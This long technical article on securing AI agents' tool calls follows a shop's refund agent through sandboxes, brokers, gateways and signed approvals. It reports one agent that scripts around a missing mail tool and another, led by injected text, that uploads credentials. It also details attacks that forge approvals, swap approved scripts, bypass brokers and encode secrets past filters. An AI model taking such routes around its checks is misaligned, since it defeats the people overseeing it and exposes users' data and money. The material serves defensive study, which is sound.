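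**Vercel's relay.** Vercel publishes packages that connect its AI development kit to two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, while some of its tools run on the host machine, where the credentials are. A relay carries requests between the two. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the relay only if untrusted code was already running in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session with at least one host tool. That code could come from a malicious software dependency or build script.

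The relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. The attacker's code could pass this check by including that text in its command line, without any request from the model. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* lists secret lookups, deployment operations and cloud API calls among the host tools an attacker could invoke this way. The harm was again limited to what the tools exposed by the developer could do. NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describes the same flaw in the OpenCode package.

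Vercel replaced the path test with a one-time authorisation. The software that monitors the model's output records each tool call as the model makes it, and the relay accepts a request only if its tool name and input exactly match a recorded call. Each authorisation works once and expires soon afterwards. The relay therefore rejects malicious code that asks for a different secret or asks for the same one again. The fix is in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The database entry for Codex names the OpenCode package by mistake.

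On the CVSS severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10, AWS's flaw scored 8.6 and Vercel's 6.3. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, attributes Vercel's lower score partly to the fact that an attacker must already have code inside the sandbox. When The Hacker News published its report, the advisories and CVE records did not state whether anyone had exploited the flaws before the patches. Ingber and Ivgi had sent working demonstrations to the vendors but had not published them.

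Wysopal (2026) argues in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that in each of these cases the runtime accepted some proxy for the model's authorisation without proving that the model had authorised anything. The fixes block calls that the model did not make, but a model influenced by a prompt injection makes its calls in the normal way. If a customer's email leads the support agent to request 950 pounds, Vercel's method would issue a valid one-time authorisation for that amount, so the shop still needs the ceiling.

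A forged history can also do damage without containing a tool call. According to Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, a forged tool result can misrepresent what a tool returned and so steer the model's next step. In the shop, a false entry saying that the warehouse has received a returned kettle might be enough to make the model issue a real refund call. The history may also affect the system prompt, because the Pydantic AI framework does not generate a new one when the developer passes in an existing history, according to Pydantic's *Message history*. If the shop's website let customers' browsers hold the conversation and send it back, a customer could remove the shop's instructions first.

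Upgrading packages won't remove every such path. The open-source Strands kit for Python still has a comparable shortcut, and its documentation tells developers to keep untrusted input away from it. Wysopal notes that a dependency scanner looks for advisories against particular versions, so it can detect that an application contains Strands but not that the application passes untrusted messages to the shortcut. To find that out, someone has to trace where the message history comes from.

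### Substitute routes

*Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Greenberg, 2026) retells a story that Michael Forrester of Accenture told at the MCP Dev Summit in Toronto. An employee wanted an agent to send an email. The company had not given the agent a mail tool, so the agent wrote a PowerShell script that sent the message through the employee's own Outlook. Forrester did not regard this as a security violation, because the agent had used capabilities already available on an approved machine. The anecdote is second-hand and does not name the company, but any agent with a shell on a signed-in computer could plausibly do the same.

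This happened without a dispatcher malfunction or any forgery. Even a perfect gate on the mail tool would have had no mail call to check. The company could have put a gate on the shell, which is also a tool, but that gate would have had to infer from a script's text that running it would send mail, and text matching did badly in Jing's benchmark.

Substitute routes arise because general tools such as a shell or a browser save developers from writing a separate tool for every task. People run agents on their own laptops, where they are already signed in to their accounts, and keys often sit in environment variables because that is a standard way to pass them to a program. A key may also give much broader access than you would expect from the list of tools. Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, found that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with broad privileges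 across the customer's whole account by default.

Greenberg recommends starting from the action instead of the list of tools. For sending mail, he lists the mail tool, the shell, a browser signed in to webmail and any token with permission to send. For each route, he then asks whose identity the mail service sees, because that determines what the service will allow. The same exercise for the shop's refunds might look like this:

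| Route to a refund | Identity that the payment provider sees |
|---|---|
| The `issue_refund` tool | The support agent's restricted key |
| A shell, with a payment key in an environment variable | The owner of that key, who may have far wider powers |
| A browser signed in to the provider's website | The member of staff who signed in |
| A tool that marks orders as returned, if a nightly job refunds returned orders | The nightly job |

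The last route needs no shell, browser or stray key. Even if both tools checked their arguments carefully, the agent could still cause a refund of any size by changing the status of an expensive order. A developer who reviews the tools one at a time will probably miss this, because another program issues the refund in response to the order's status.

A gateway doesn't solve this, because it can't stop traffic that never passes through it. Forrester recommends a gateway as the single path between agents and tools, but the abstract for his session on the subject lists "the paths agents find around the control plane" among the things that break at scale. Monitoring the machine may not reveal much either. Wysopal describes an internal test at the games company Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to upload credentials to a public repository.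 Roblox's security software on the machine recorded a normal process making a normal network request.

Greenberg advises having the mail service itself refuse the request. To do this, the service must be able to distinguish the agent from the employee. In Forrester's story it couldn't, because the message came from the employee's account and the employee is allowed to send mail. The company would have to give the agent its own account and keep it out of the employee's. Otherwise, it would have to remove the routes around the policy check by running the agent in a sandbox without Outlook, a signed-in browser or keys.

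### How far each safeguard reaches

| Safeguard | Direct call | Forged call | Substitute route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt, or the model's own caution | No effect | No effect if the model never runs | May help, but unreliable |
| Policy check in the wrapper | Skipped | Works only if the forged call goes through the wrapper | Skipped |
| Policy check inside the tool | Works | Works | Skipped |
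| Limit set by the mail service or payment provider | Works | Works | Works if the limit covers the identity used |

In this table, "works" means that the safeguard stops calls its rules forbid. A forged request to send 60 pounds to a verified account would still pass the check inside the tool, as a genuine one would.

Prompt instructions work best on substitute routes because the model still chooses what to do there, even though no policy check runs. An instruction never to send mail might well have stopped the agent in Forrester's story, which involved no attacker. Such an instruction would be a poor defence against prompt injection, and it does nothing about a retry job or a forged call that the dispatcher runs directly.

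The control in the bottom row of the table covers the most paths, but it is also the least precise, because a payment provider doesn't know which customers the shop has verified or whether the kettle was broken. If the provider can't enforce the 100-pound limit, the shop has to enforce it in the tool and make sure that nothing else the agent can reach, including its shell and browser, has a key or a signed-in session that can pay refunds.

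## Making the policy check the only way to act

The shop's check now runs inside `issue_refund`, so the support agent, the retry job and the nightly batch all go through it. But the payment key is still in the same program, where any code can use it without calling `issue_refund`. The agent may also have a shell, a browser and an open internet connection. To close these routes around the check, the shop has to change what the agent's program holds and what it can reach.

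### Moving the check and the key out of the agent's program

The shop can turn the refund tool into a separate service that holds the payment key, runs the policy check and instructs the payment provider. The agent's program keeps only a short function that sends requests to that service:

```python
# in the agent's program, which has no payment key
def issue_refund(account, amount_pence, session):
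    return refund_service.request(account, amount_pence, session)

# in the refund service, which has the only key
def handle(caller, account, amount_pence, session):
    customer = verify(session)        # a token signed by the shop's website
    if not policy_allows(caller, customer, account, amount_pence):
        raise Refused()
    provider.refund(account, amount_pence)
```

An attacker who takes over the agent's program can still request refunds, but the same 100-pound limit applies to every request. The shop also has to cancel the old key, because a copy left in an environment variable would still work from a shell.

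Moving the key also leaves the nightly job that refunds returned orders without a key of its own, so the job has to call the refund service, which applies the ceiling.

Earlier versions of the check took the customer's identity from the agent's runtime, so an attacker who controlled the runtime could name any customer. The website therefore signs a `session` token when a customer logs in, and the refund service verifies the signature. The attacker could still misuse the tokens of customers who are chatting at that moment, but couldn't forge new ones.

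The shop can't add its own code to a mail service that another company runs, but a gateway can hold the credential for that service and attach it to each approved request on the way out. The gateway must tie each credential to a fixed destination. Otherwise it could repeat the flaw in the Strands web-request tool, which could send an operator's credential to an attacker's server. The same arrangement suits the key that the agent uses to reach its language model, as Commey (2026) recommends in *Names Are Not Objects* but has not built.

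### A narrow identity and few destinations

The agent in Forrester's story acted through the employee's account. An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than the people it works for. The shop's support agent needs to read orders and request refunds, while an agent that writes product descriptions needs neither.

In Commey's design, each agent has its own pair of cryptographic keys and signs every request with the private one. The design derives the agent's identifier from the public key, so an agent can't claim another's identifier without the matching private key. The operator grants each identifier a set of tools. Signatures matter even on a single computer, because any program the same user runs can connect to the checking service. In Commey's tests, three more attacks succeeded without authentication, and two more without protection against replayed requests.

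An agent with few permissions can still leak whatever it can read. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of destinations, but an ordinary firewall has little information for telling safe connections from harmful ones. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) point out that a package download and a theft of data can both appear to the operating system as a connection to some address on port 443. Their system therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests to check the full URL and the contents.

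Redirects also need checking, because an approved website can send the caller to an address the policy has not approved. Commey's system checks every redirect against the policy, and it approves each host only for a specific port, so permission to use one service on a machine doesn't extend to the others.

Most agents reach their language model over the internet, so one outbound connection usually has to stay open. For *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that decrypts and logs traffic to the model provider but always lets it through. This is safe only if the provider does not work with the attacker, which they explicitly assume.

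### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), published in October 2026, combines most of these measures for coding agents, which read and change software on a developer's computer. It assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the runtime and any code the agent writes, and aims to limit the damage the attacker can do.

The agent runs in a cell, which is a sandbox enforced by the operating system. It can load its own program, read its signing key and connect to one local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine). It can't read the contents of its own project's files, start another program or open a network connection. To do any of these, it must send a request through the socket to a broker, a separate program that checks the request and carries it out. Commey acknowledges that direct access to the project's files would be faster, but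 the policy needs to cover reads of sensitive files.

The broker first authenticates the request, then works out which object it actually refers to. Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, but that file is a link to `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. A check of the name alone would allow the request. The broker follows the link, applies the rule for `.env` and holds the request for a human, who is shown "read .env". When the broker later opens the file, it confirms it is the same file. It also writes an audit record before it acts.

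Refunds have the same weakness if the shop verifies a label, such as C-1042, instead of the bank account it refers to. If someone changes the bank details after C-1042 is verified, the label still passes the check and the money goes to a stranger. The refund service should look up the bank account first, then check that the account itself is verified.

A check in the broker is not enough when the agent asks it to start a program, because a running Python script, for example, can open files without sending the broker a request. ZTAC therefore translates the broker's file rules into a sandbox for each program it starts. A running program can't wait for a human, so the sandbox refuses whatever the broker would have held for review. It also blocks network access and prevents the program from starting others. When Commey removed the file rules from this sandbox but still confined programs to the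 project folder, seven more attacks succeeded.

The file rules default to allow rather than deny, so the agent can access any file inside the project that matches no rule. Twenty-six default rules protect likely credentials and files that other tools may run later. Someone has to update these rules as developers adopt new tools.

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely. ZTAC's trusted code is 3,164 lines long, which one person could read in a few days. That count excludes the libraries ZTAC uses and the macOS kernel and sandbox it depends on.

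### Results of 74 attacks

Commey scripted 74 attacks and ran them against five configurations. In the first, the agent had direct access to its tools. The second had an allowlist of tools, and the third added a sandbox around the agent's commands, modelled on those in current products. The fourth used ZTAC's broker but left the agent's own process unconfined, and the fifth was the full system. After each attack, a program checked whether it had succeeded, for example by looking for a stolen password in a server's log.

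With direct access, every attack succeeded. The table shows how many succeeded in the other four configurations, with the number held for human review in brackets:

| Category | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files left for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
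| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Request protocol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

When nothing confined the agent's process, all 10 attempts to bypass the broker succeeded. The broker blocked or held all but two of the other 64 attacks, but this gave little protection because the unconfined agent could read private keys, alter stored approvals and truncate the audit log without sending the broker anything. An organisation that uses a good gateway but runs its agent on an ordinary laptop has much the same weakness.

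Two attacks succeeded against the full system by encoding a secret in traffic to an approved destination. The broker scans outgoing requests for known patterns such as private keys, but an agent can always rewrite a secret so that it no longer matches. Commey suggests either tracking sensitive data as it moves or never giving one agent both the data and a way to send it out. ZTAC only partly supports the second option, because all agents on a broker share the same list of destinations.

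The 14 attacks held for review count as neither successes nor blocks because the simulated reviewer did not act on them. A tired reviewer might approve some of them.

The suite includes replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents involving coding agents. The allowlist failed in all 10, and the version with a command sandbox failed in six. ZTAC blocked seven and held three. The replays were reconstructions in Commey's own test environment and did not involve the affected products.

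Commey designed both the system and the attacks, and the tests used one small Python project. A different choice of attacks would give a different number, so 66 of 74 should not be read as the rate at which allowlists fail in practice. The result for the 10 direct attacks depends less on that choice. An unconfined process has all the permissions of the user who started it, so nothing stopped those attacks.

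### What the confinement costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for human approval. It also completed 4 of 7 longer workflows. The two allowlist configurations completed every operation and workflow. ZTAC's failed workflows involved a build that starts other programs, a Python virtual environment (a separate set of installed packages) and a commit shortcut that the policy blocks by design.

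The workflow result is the more worrying one for coding agents. Build tools routinely start other programs, and Commey blocks this partly because a leftover process could interfere with later checks. A refund agent doesn't need to start programs, so the same restriction would hardly affect the shop.

A request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 of those, mainly to save a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request. ZTAC adds 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the time it takes to start a program. Few users would notice these delays, because a language model takes seconds to respond. Throughput may be a bigger problem, because the broker handles one request at a time. This limits it to about 300 small file reads a second, and one slow program delays every agent that shares the broker.

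The prototype runs only on macOS, and the sandbox for launched programs would be hard to move to Linux. Commey tested it with scripted requests and has not yet run an existing agent product inside a cell.

### The same policy with and without a sandbox

Jing's benchmark for Windows agents also measures what confinement adds. Two of its eight variants are identical except that one has an operating-system sandbox. Of the 117 disguised attacks that could run, 30.8% got through without the sandbox and 7.7% got through with it. The sandbox stopped 27 attacks that the policy check had let through and let in none that the check had stopped.

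Those figures come from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing then re-ran 94 of the commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 runs that properly tested it, five (7.6%) took effect. This rate is close to the model's 7.7%, but the match gives the model only limited support, because the model also predicted five successes among the 94 commands and was wrong about all five. A more convincing test compared the same commands with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the command ran only when the sandbox was off, and no command ran only when it was on.

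One of the five successful commands exposed a gap in the sandbox by deleting a file on another volume (roughly, another drive) without an error message. The sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the agent's working folder, but it blocked deletions outside that folder only on the same volume. Jing's model was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deleting. Anyone who relies on a sandbox should test the two separately.

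The version with the sandbox also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), after Jing excluded five refusals that were errors in the model. The policy check refused none of them. Jing traces the problem to a mismatch between two lists, because the policy check's list allowed work in the temporary folder and the sandbox's did not. ZTAC generates the sandbox from the broker's policy, which should make such mismatches rarer, although ZTAC also makes the sandbox stricter on purpose.

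Jing tested on a single Windows machine, and Commey on a single Mac. Both are sole authors who evaluated their own systems. Their percentages aren't comparable, but in both studies a policy check without confinement failed to stop a large share of attacks.

### Checking system calls instead of tool calls

A check at the dispatcher receives the tool's name, its arguments and often the whole conversation, but no information about what the tool does while running. Joos and Pradel measured how much this matters using 340 attacks on an agent that fixes software bugs, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent.

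One of the four was a malicious tool that did its advertised job and also did something harmful. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each tool call, let 89.4% of these attacks succeed. Drift, which compares each call with a plan, let all of them succeed. This is unsurprising because the calls themselves looked normal. Joos and Pradel's own system, AgentBouncer, checks system calls and let 7.1% succeed. Across all 340 attacks, it cut the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%.

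AgentBouncer makes the operating system wait for a decision before opening a file, starting a program or stopping a process. Fixed rules and stored decisions from earlier requests settle nearly all cases. A language model judges the rest by how safe the action is and whether the task needs it. On average, the model judged 7.8 of about 28,000 requests per task. The system added 47 seconds and about a third of a US cent to each task.

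Using a language model brings back some of the uncertainty that a policy check in code is meant to remove. Attacks that planted text in the user's task succeeded 14.1% of the time, against 7.1% for other attacks. Joos and Pradel also tried AgentBouncer without the model, so that it refused everything the fixed rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks, compared with 72.94% when the model was used. Default deny works for a refund tool because the shop can list the few things the tool should do. It's much harder to write such a list in advance for an agent that edits arbitrary software.

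System calls also leave out information. In one category, 5 of 20 attacks succeeded because the model received the name of a file but not the text the agent was about to write to it.

Hempel and colleagues run the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and place their monitor, KAIROS, outside it. A tool call and a script written by the agent both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so the agent can't avoid the check by choosing a different method. The policy allows, refuses or defers each action. A deferred action can often wait while the agent continues on a provisional copy of its files, and a second language model later decides whether to release the action.

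On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When Hempel and colleagues refused every deferred action instead, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. AgentDojo's tools are simulations inside one program, so there was no virtual machine boundary for the attacks to cross, and an adapter passed the tool names and arguments to the monitor. The attack result is therefore strong evidence about the policy and the second model but weak evidence about the boundary.

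In a real deployment, the monitor would have less information. It would receive a web request to the payment provider containing the number 6000, but its policy could not identify that number as the amount of a refund. Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap and regard checks on tool calls as a complement to their own.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces its system calls and keeps the result only if the policy allows it. It also labels data, so if an agent copies the customer list into a report, the report is labelled sensitive too, and the policy blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy.

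Tether blocked all 344 attack runs that it was able to model, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The restriction to runs it could model leaves out a lot. Sistla and colleagues also examined the runs that they could replay but not fully model, from two benchmarks:

| Reason that Tether could not fully model the run | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Judging it requires understanding content, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit | 28.2% | 22.1% |
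| It uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

Tether can block background processes and databases entirely, but it can't yet distinguish harmful database queries from harmless ones. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, so a new user should expect a wrong-refusal rate above 4.7%.

### One gateway or a check in every service

The positions differ mainly in what information reaches the check:

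| Where the check runs | What it receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Tool name, arguments and conversation | What a tool or script does while running; calls from other code |
| Central gateway | Every request that the operator routes through it | Other routes; calls between services behind it |
| Inside each service | Every request to that service, from any caller | Most of the conversation; effects in other services |
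| System calls or the edge of a virtual machine | File and network activity, whatever caused it | The purpose of an action; effects inside remote services |

A gateway is the easiest of these to manage because the shop can write its rules, keep its credentials and collect its logs in one place, and a change to a rule takes effect for every tool at once. A gateway also works for services whose code the shop can't change.

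In a talk at the MCP Dev Summit in New York, Michael Schwartz, the founder of the identity-software company Gluu, objected to relying only on a gateway. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he accepted that a gateway is a natural chokepoint but argued that stopping there "would imply that all the traffic is trusted beyond the gateway". Zero trust, the practice of checking every request wherever it comes from, is supposed to avoid that assumption. Schwartz wants a policy engine inside each service. He offered no measurements, and his company works in this field.

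In the shop, for example, the gateway checks the agent's request to mark an order as returned, which looks harmless. If the order service then calls the refund service without going through the gateway, only a check inside the refund service would catch a wrong amount.

Separate checks take more work. Each one produces its own log, and Biometric Update reports that Schwartz expects people to need more "operational leverage" to make use of that data. The shop would also have to keep the rules consistent across its services, because an agent could exploit any service still using an old version. A daily limit on total payments is harder to enforce too, since each service counts only its own payments.

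The shop can use both. The gateway can hold the mail credential and check outgoing messages, because the shop can't put a policy engine inside another company's mail service. The refund service can run its own check on every request, whether it comes from the gateway, the order service or the retry job.

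## Tying an approval to the exact call that runs

The refund service refuses refunds above 100 pounds, so the agent cannot refund a customer whose 240-pound coffee machine arrives broken. Suppose the shop relaxes the rule so that the service holds refunds between 100 and 500 pounds until a member of staff approves them, and still refuses anything larger.

Staff approve the refund at one moment and the service pays it at another. In between, the software has to store the fact that somebody approved it, and anyone who can present that stored fact gets a refund that the service would otherwise have held. An approval is therefore an authorisation credential, much like a signed cheque. An attacker who controls the agent could misuse it in several ways:

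- Forge an approval that nobody gave.
- Present a genuine approval twice and collect 480 pounds.
- Get approval for 240 pounds, then present it with a call for 480.
- Leave the call alone, but change the bank details behind C-1042 before the service pays.

### Forged approvals in Google's kit

Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation, and then holds calls to that tool until a person approves them. Before version 2.5.0, an attacker who could add or alter events in an agent's session history could forge that approval and run a tool without permission. This flaw is CVE-2026-18236, which Google rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the kit did not verify three facts:

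1. that the tool belonged to the agent running it
2. that the tool required confirmation at all
3. that the arguments in the confirmation matched the original call in the history

The system should check that the tool requires confirmation, because a tool that never asks for it has no requests waiting, so an approval for it is either a mistake or a forgery. The system should also check that the call's arguments match the ones approved. Otherwise, a confirmation for a 240-pound refund could authorise a 480-pound one.

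Version 2.5.0 checks all three facts and compares the tool's name with the original call, as The Hacker News reported. These comparisons rely on the history, so an attacker who can add entries that look like the model's own might also plant a matching "original" call. The shop should keep its list of pending approvals where neither the agent nor the customer can write to it.

### Vercel's signed approvals

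In the usual chat set-up for Vercel's AI development kit, the server doesn't store the conversation between turns. The customer's browser sends back the whole history each time, including any approvals, so the customer controls that history.

Until June 2026, the kit took approved calls from that history and ran them without checking their arguments against the tool's schema or confirming that the tool needed approval. A customer could insert a call marked as approved, with any arguments. Vercel fixed this by repeating both checks before the call runs, and credited the finding to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and to Anthropic's security team.

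Those checks don't stop every forgery, because changing 24,000 pence to 48,000 still leaves a valid whole number. Vercel's *Tool Approvals* therefore recommends signatures for sensitive tools. The developer gives the server a secret, which the server uses to compute an HMAC, a signature that only a holder of the secret can produce. The signature covers the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments. When the approval comes back, the server recomputes the signature and refuses the call if the one supplied is missing or different. It also checks the call against the current policy again, and refuses any call the policy doesn't allow, even if the signature is valid.

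Signing is optional, and without it a customer can still get past the human reviewer with a well-formed forgery. With signing, the server will reject a genuine approval if the operator changes the signing secret while that approval is waiting, as Vercel's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* explains.

The signature doesn't cover an expiry time or limit the number of uses. A customer who kept an old history might be able to reuse the same approval a week later. The shop could prevent this by having the refund service record the call ID of each refund it pays and reject any repeated ID.

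The first version of the signature also had a flaw in how it combined the fields. It put a line break between them, although a tool's name or a call's ID could itself contain a line break. With `\n` standing for a line break, these two different calls produce the same text:

```
tool "a\nb", ID "c"      ->  a\nb\nc
tool "a",    ID "b\nc"   ->  a\nb\nc
```

So a signature for one of them was also valid for the other. Vercel fixed this in July 2026 by encoding the fields as JSON, which represents a line break inside a field differently from the boundary between fields. In another release, Vercel fixed a lookup that failed to treat a crafted approval ID as unknown if it matched the name of a property that ordinary JavaScript objects inherit.

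### A sound approval, step by step

The refund service can avoid most of these problems by keeping the approval itself and giving the agent only a reference number. For the coffee machine, it would work like this:

1. The service looks up the bank account behind C-1042 and writes out the whole call in a canonical form, so that the same call always produces the same bytes. For example, amounts are always whole numbers of pence and the fields always come in the same order.
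2. The service computes a cryptographic digest of the tool's name, the arguments, the bank account and the identities of the agent and the customer. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any of these change, and there is no practical way to find a second call with the same one.
3. The service stores the digest with an expiry time, marks the request as pending and sends the agent its ID.
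4. A member of staff reads the full call and approves it on a page that the agent can't use.
5. The agent sends the call again with the ID. The service looks up the bank account again, recomputes the digest and applies the current policy.
6. If everything still matches, the service marks the approval as used and then instructs the payment provider.

Now suppose that injected text leads the agent to change the amount after staff have approved it:

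| Check just before payment | 240 pounds, as approved | 480 pounds, altered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the account verified? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount within the 500-pound ceiling? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the approval genuine, in date and unused? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the digest match? | Yes | No |
| Result | Pay | Refuse |

Only the digest reveals the change. The ceiling would have caught a request for 600 pounds, but an attacker who knows the ceiling can stay below it.

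The service could instead store the call itself and run that copy, ignoring any arguments the agent sends later. The agent then couldn't alter the amount, but the service would still need to look up the bank account again, because somebody could change it while the request waits.

Marking the approval as used takes some care. If the service reads the approval's status and updates it in a separate step, two copies of the request that arrive together may both find it unused. The service can do both in one database command:

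```sql
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = :id AND status = 'approved'
  AND digest = :digest AND expires_at > now()
```

The database runs the command's test and change atomically, so nothing can happen between them. The service pays if the command changes one row and refuses if it changes none. The altered request for 480 pounds changes no rows, so the approval for 240 pounds is still available.

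The service might crash after it marks the approval as used but before it pays. Paying first would be worse, since a crash after payment would leave the approval marked as unused and allow a second payment. The shop can use the approval's ID as the idempotency key and let the retry job finish the payment. The provider then pays at most once, however often the job tries.

### Measured effects of exact matching and single use

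Jing measured two of these protections in the Windows system described earlier, where an agent can save a script, get it approved and have a separate executor run it. The first implementation checked only the agent's structured request, so an agent could replace the script's contents after approval. Jing then had the policy gate record a digest of the file's bytes, which the executor recomputes before running the script.

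With the executor's check, the system blocked 28 of 31 post-approval changes (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). The two configurations were otherwise identical, so the improvement comes from the check. In a separate test that actually ran the scripts, two of seven variants of the swap deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it. The check made no difference to the disguised commands in the benchmark, because the agent doesn't alter those after approval.

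The system also accepted some approvals more than once. It blocked 77.8% of replays at first and 100% after Jing made approvals single-use. The executor itself now records each use. If a separate program did this after the action, a failure in that program could leave the approval reusable.

These percentages come from a small set of cases, so another set could easily give different figures. The real deletions are harder to dismiss because they show that a system with an approval step could still run something nobody had approved.

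### Approvals for files and repositories

The shop's approval depends on one bank account, but a coding agent's targets are more complicated. Commey found two flaws in early versions of Zero-Trust Agent Cells, and both could be exploited without changing the request.

In the first, an agent requested approval to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate. After the reviewer approved, the agent pointed the link at `.env`, the file with the passwords, and presented the approval. The approval still matched because the request still named `cert.txt`.

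The second involved git, the program that records versions of a software project. A developer first stages changes, then commits them to the project's history. The agent staged a spelling correction and asked to commit it. After getting approval, it also staged a backdoor, and the commit included both.

The repaired system ties each approval to the requesting agent, the tool, the arguments and the file the name actually refers to. For git, it adds the current commit and branch, the staged changes and a stored list of branches and tags. If the agent wants to create a file, the approval records that the file doesn't exist yet. The broker recomputes all of this when the agent presents the approval, which expires after ten minutes and can be used only once. When Commey removed the checks on files and repository state but kept the exact match on the request, these two additional attacks succeeded.

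The reviewer's program and the broker both update the list of approvals. If the reviewer's program had worked from an old copy, it could have restored an approval that the agent had already used, breaking the single-use rule. Commey prevents this by locking the list during each update.

The git protection doesn't cover some other branches or files that the agent has changed but not staged. Commey therefore refuses forms of the commit command that include unstaged changes. Commey also does not claim the same guarantee for commands such as `merge` and `rebase`, whose results can depend on other branches.

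A call can also have effects that none of its fields describe. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a token that covers seven fields of an approved call and found that it missed changes in the side effects of an otherwise unchanged call. Confining the program (see the previous section) can limit those effects.

### The person who approves

A digest can prove that the service paid the refund that staff approved, but not that they should have approved it. Injected text could make the agent add a moving story about a ruined birthday, and staff might believe it. In Commey's design, reviewers see the agent's stated intent alongside the actual operation, and Commey acknowledges that the intent may persuade them. The shop could show the agent's explanation separately, clearly labelled, or leave it out.

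The screen also has to show what the digest covers. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that many interfaces show only the final response or a brief summary, so users may never see the values in a tool call. Showing those values isn't always enough. Commey cites GhostApproval, an attack disclosed in July 2026, in which six coding assistants asked for approval to write to a file in the project. The file was a link to another file in the user's home directory, and the assistants displayed only the link's name. For the refund, staff should see the amount, the order and the bank account that will receive the money.

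People are less likely to read approval requests carefully when they get many of them. Commey's system asked for approval about once in every six ordinary operations. A simulated reviewer approved every request, so the test measured how often the system interrupted but not how well a person would judge the requests. Jing also leaves open how often a person would approve a harmful request. Until somebody measures this for refunds, the shop can't assume that its staff will catch most bad refunds.

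Approvals also take staff time. If a shop holds 200 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take nearly seven hours a day. Raising the threshold would cut that work but let larger refunds through without review. Commey suggests removing prompts where the risk is low, for example by allowing commits on a scratch branch.

An agent may also ask again after a refusal. Vercel suggests telling the model not to retry, but that is only a prompt instruction. The refund service can automatically reject an identical request because its digest matches the refused one. Changing the amount by a penny would avoid that rule, so the service should also limit the number of pending requests per customer.

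When nobody answers an approval request, the service has to refuse the call. Otherwise an attacker could send requests when approvers are asleep and wait for them to go through. Jing's system denies an unanswered request after a fixed time and records that no individual made the decision. Convex's *Tool Approval* describes a similar rule in the company's agent software, which denies unanswered requests when an unrelated generation starts. The rule is meant to avoid leaving tool calls without results in the message history, but it has the same protective effect.

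The expiry time for an approval request should suit the people who answer it. Ten minutes may be enough for a developer at the computer, but with that limit a shop with no night staff would refuse every large refund requested after closing. The shop could allow until noon the next day for an answer, because the service checks the account, amount and policy again before it pays.

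## Refusing to act when the audit log or the policy service fails

The refund service now checks the policy before every payment and records what it does. If the policy service or the audit log fails, the refund service has to either refuse the refund or pay it anyway.

Few people would issue a refund without a policy check, but more would be tempted to issue one without a log, because the check has already allowed it and the customer is waiting. If refunds continue while the log is down, however, anyone who can break the log can take money without leaving a trace, so an attacker who gets control of the agent would start by filling the log's disk.

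An ordinary fault also does damage. Suppose the audit log's disk fills at midnight and the agent pays 40 refunds before anyone notices. The payment provider's statement shows the amounts and accounts, but the shop can't find out which conversation led to each refund, which rule allowed it or whether a member of staff approved it. If one refund turns out to be fraudulent, the shop has little evidence for deciding whether the other 39 are too.

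### Which record comes first

The service can only refuse to act without a log if it writes to the log before it acts. This gives the following order:

1. Decide whether the policy allows the call.
2. Write the authorisation record and wait until it is safely on disk.
3. Make the payment.
4. Write the outcome record.

```python
def refund(call, context):
    if not policy_allows(call, context):        # an error here also refuses
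        log.write("refused", call.id)
        raise Refused()
    log.write_durably("authorised", call.id, call.key, call.details)
    # if that write failed, the function has already stopped
    result = provider.refund(call.details, key=call.key)
    log.write_durably("outcome", call.id, result)
    # if this write fails, the money has already gone
```

The service could crash at any point in this sequence. The table compares what the shop finds in its log afterwards with what it would find if the service wrote a single record after each payment:

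| When the service crashes | Money paid? | Log with a record before and after | Log with a record only after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the authorisation record | No | Nothing | Nothing |
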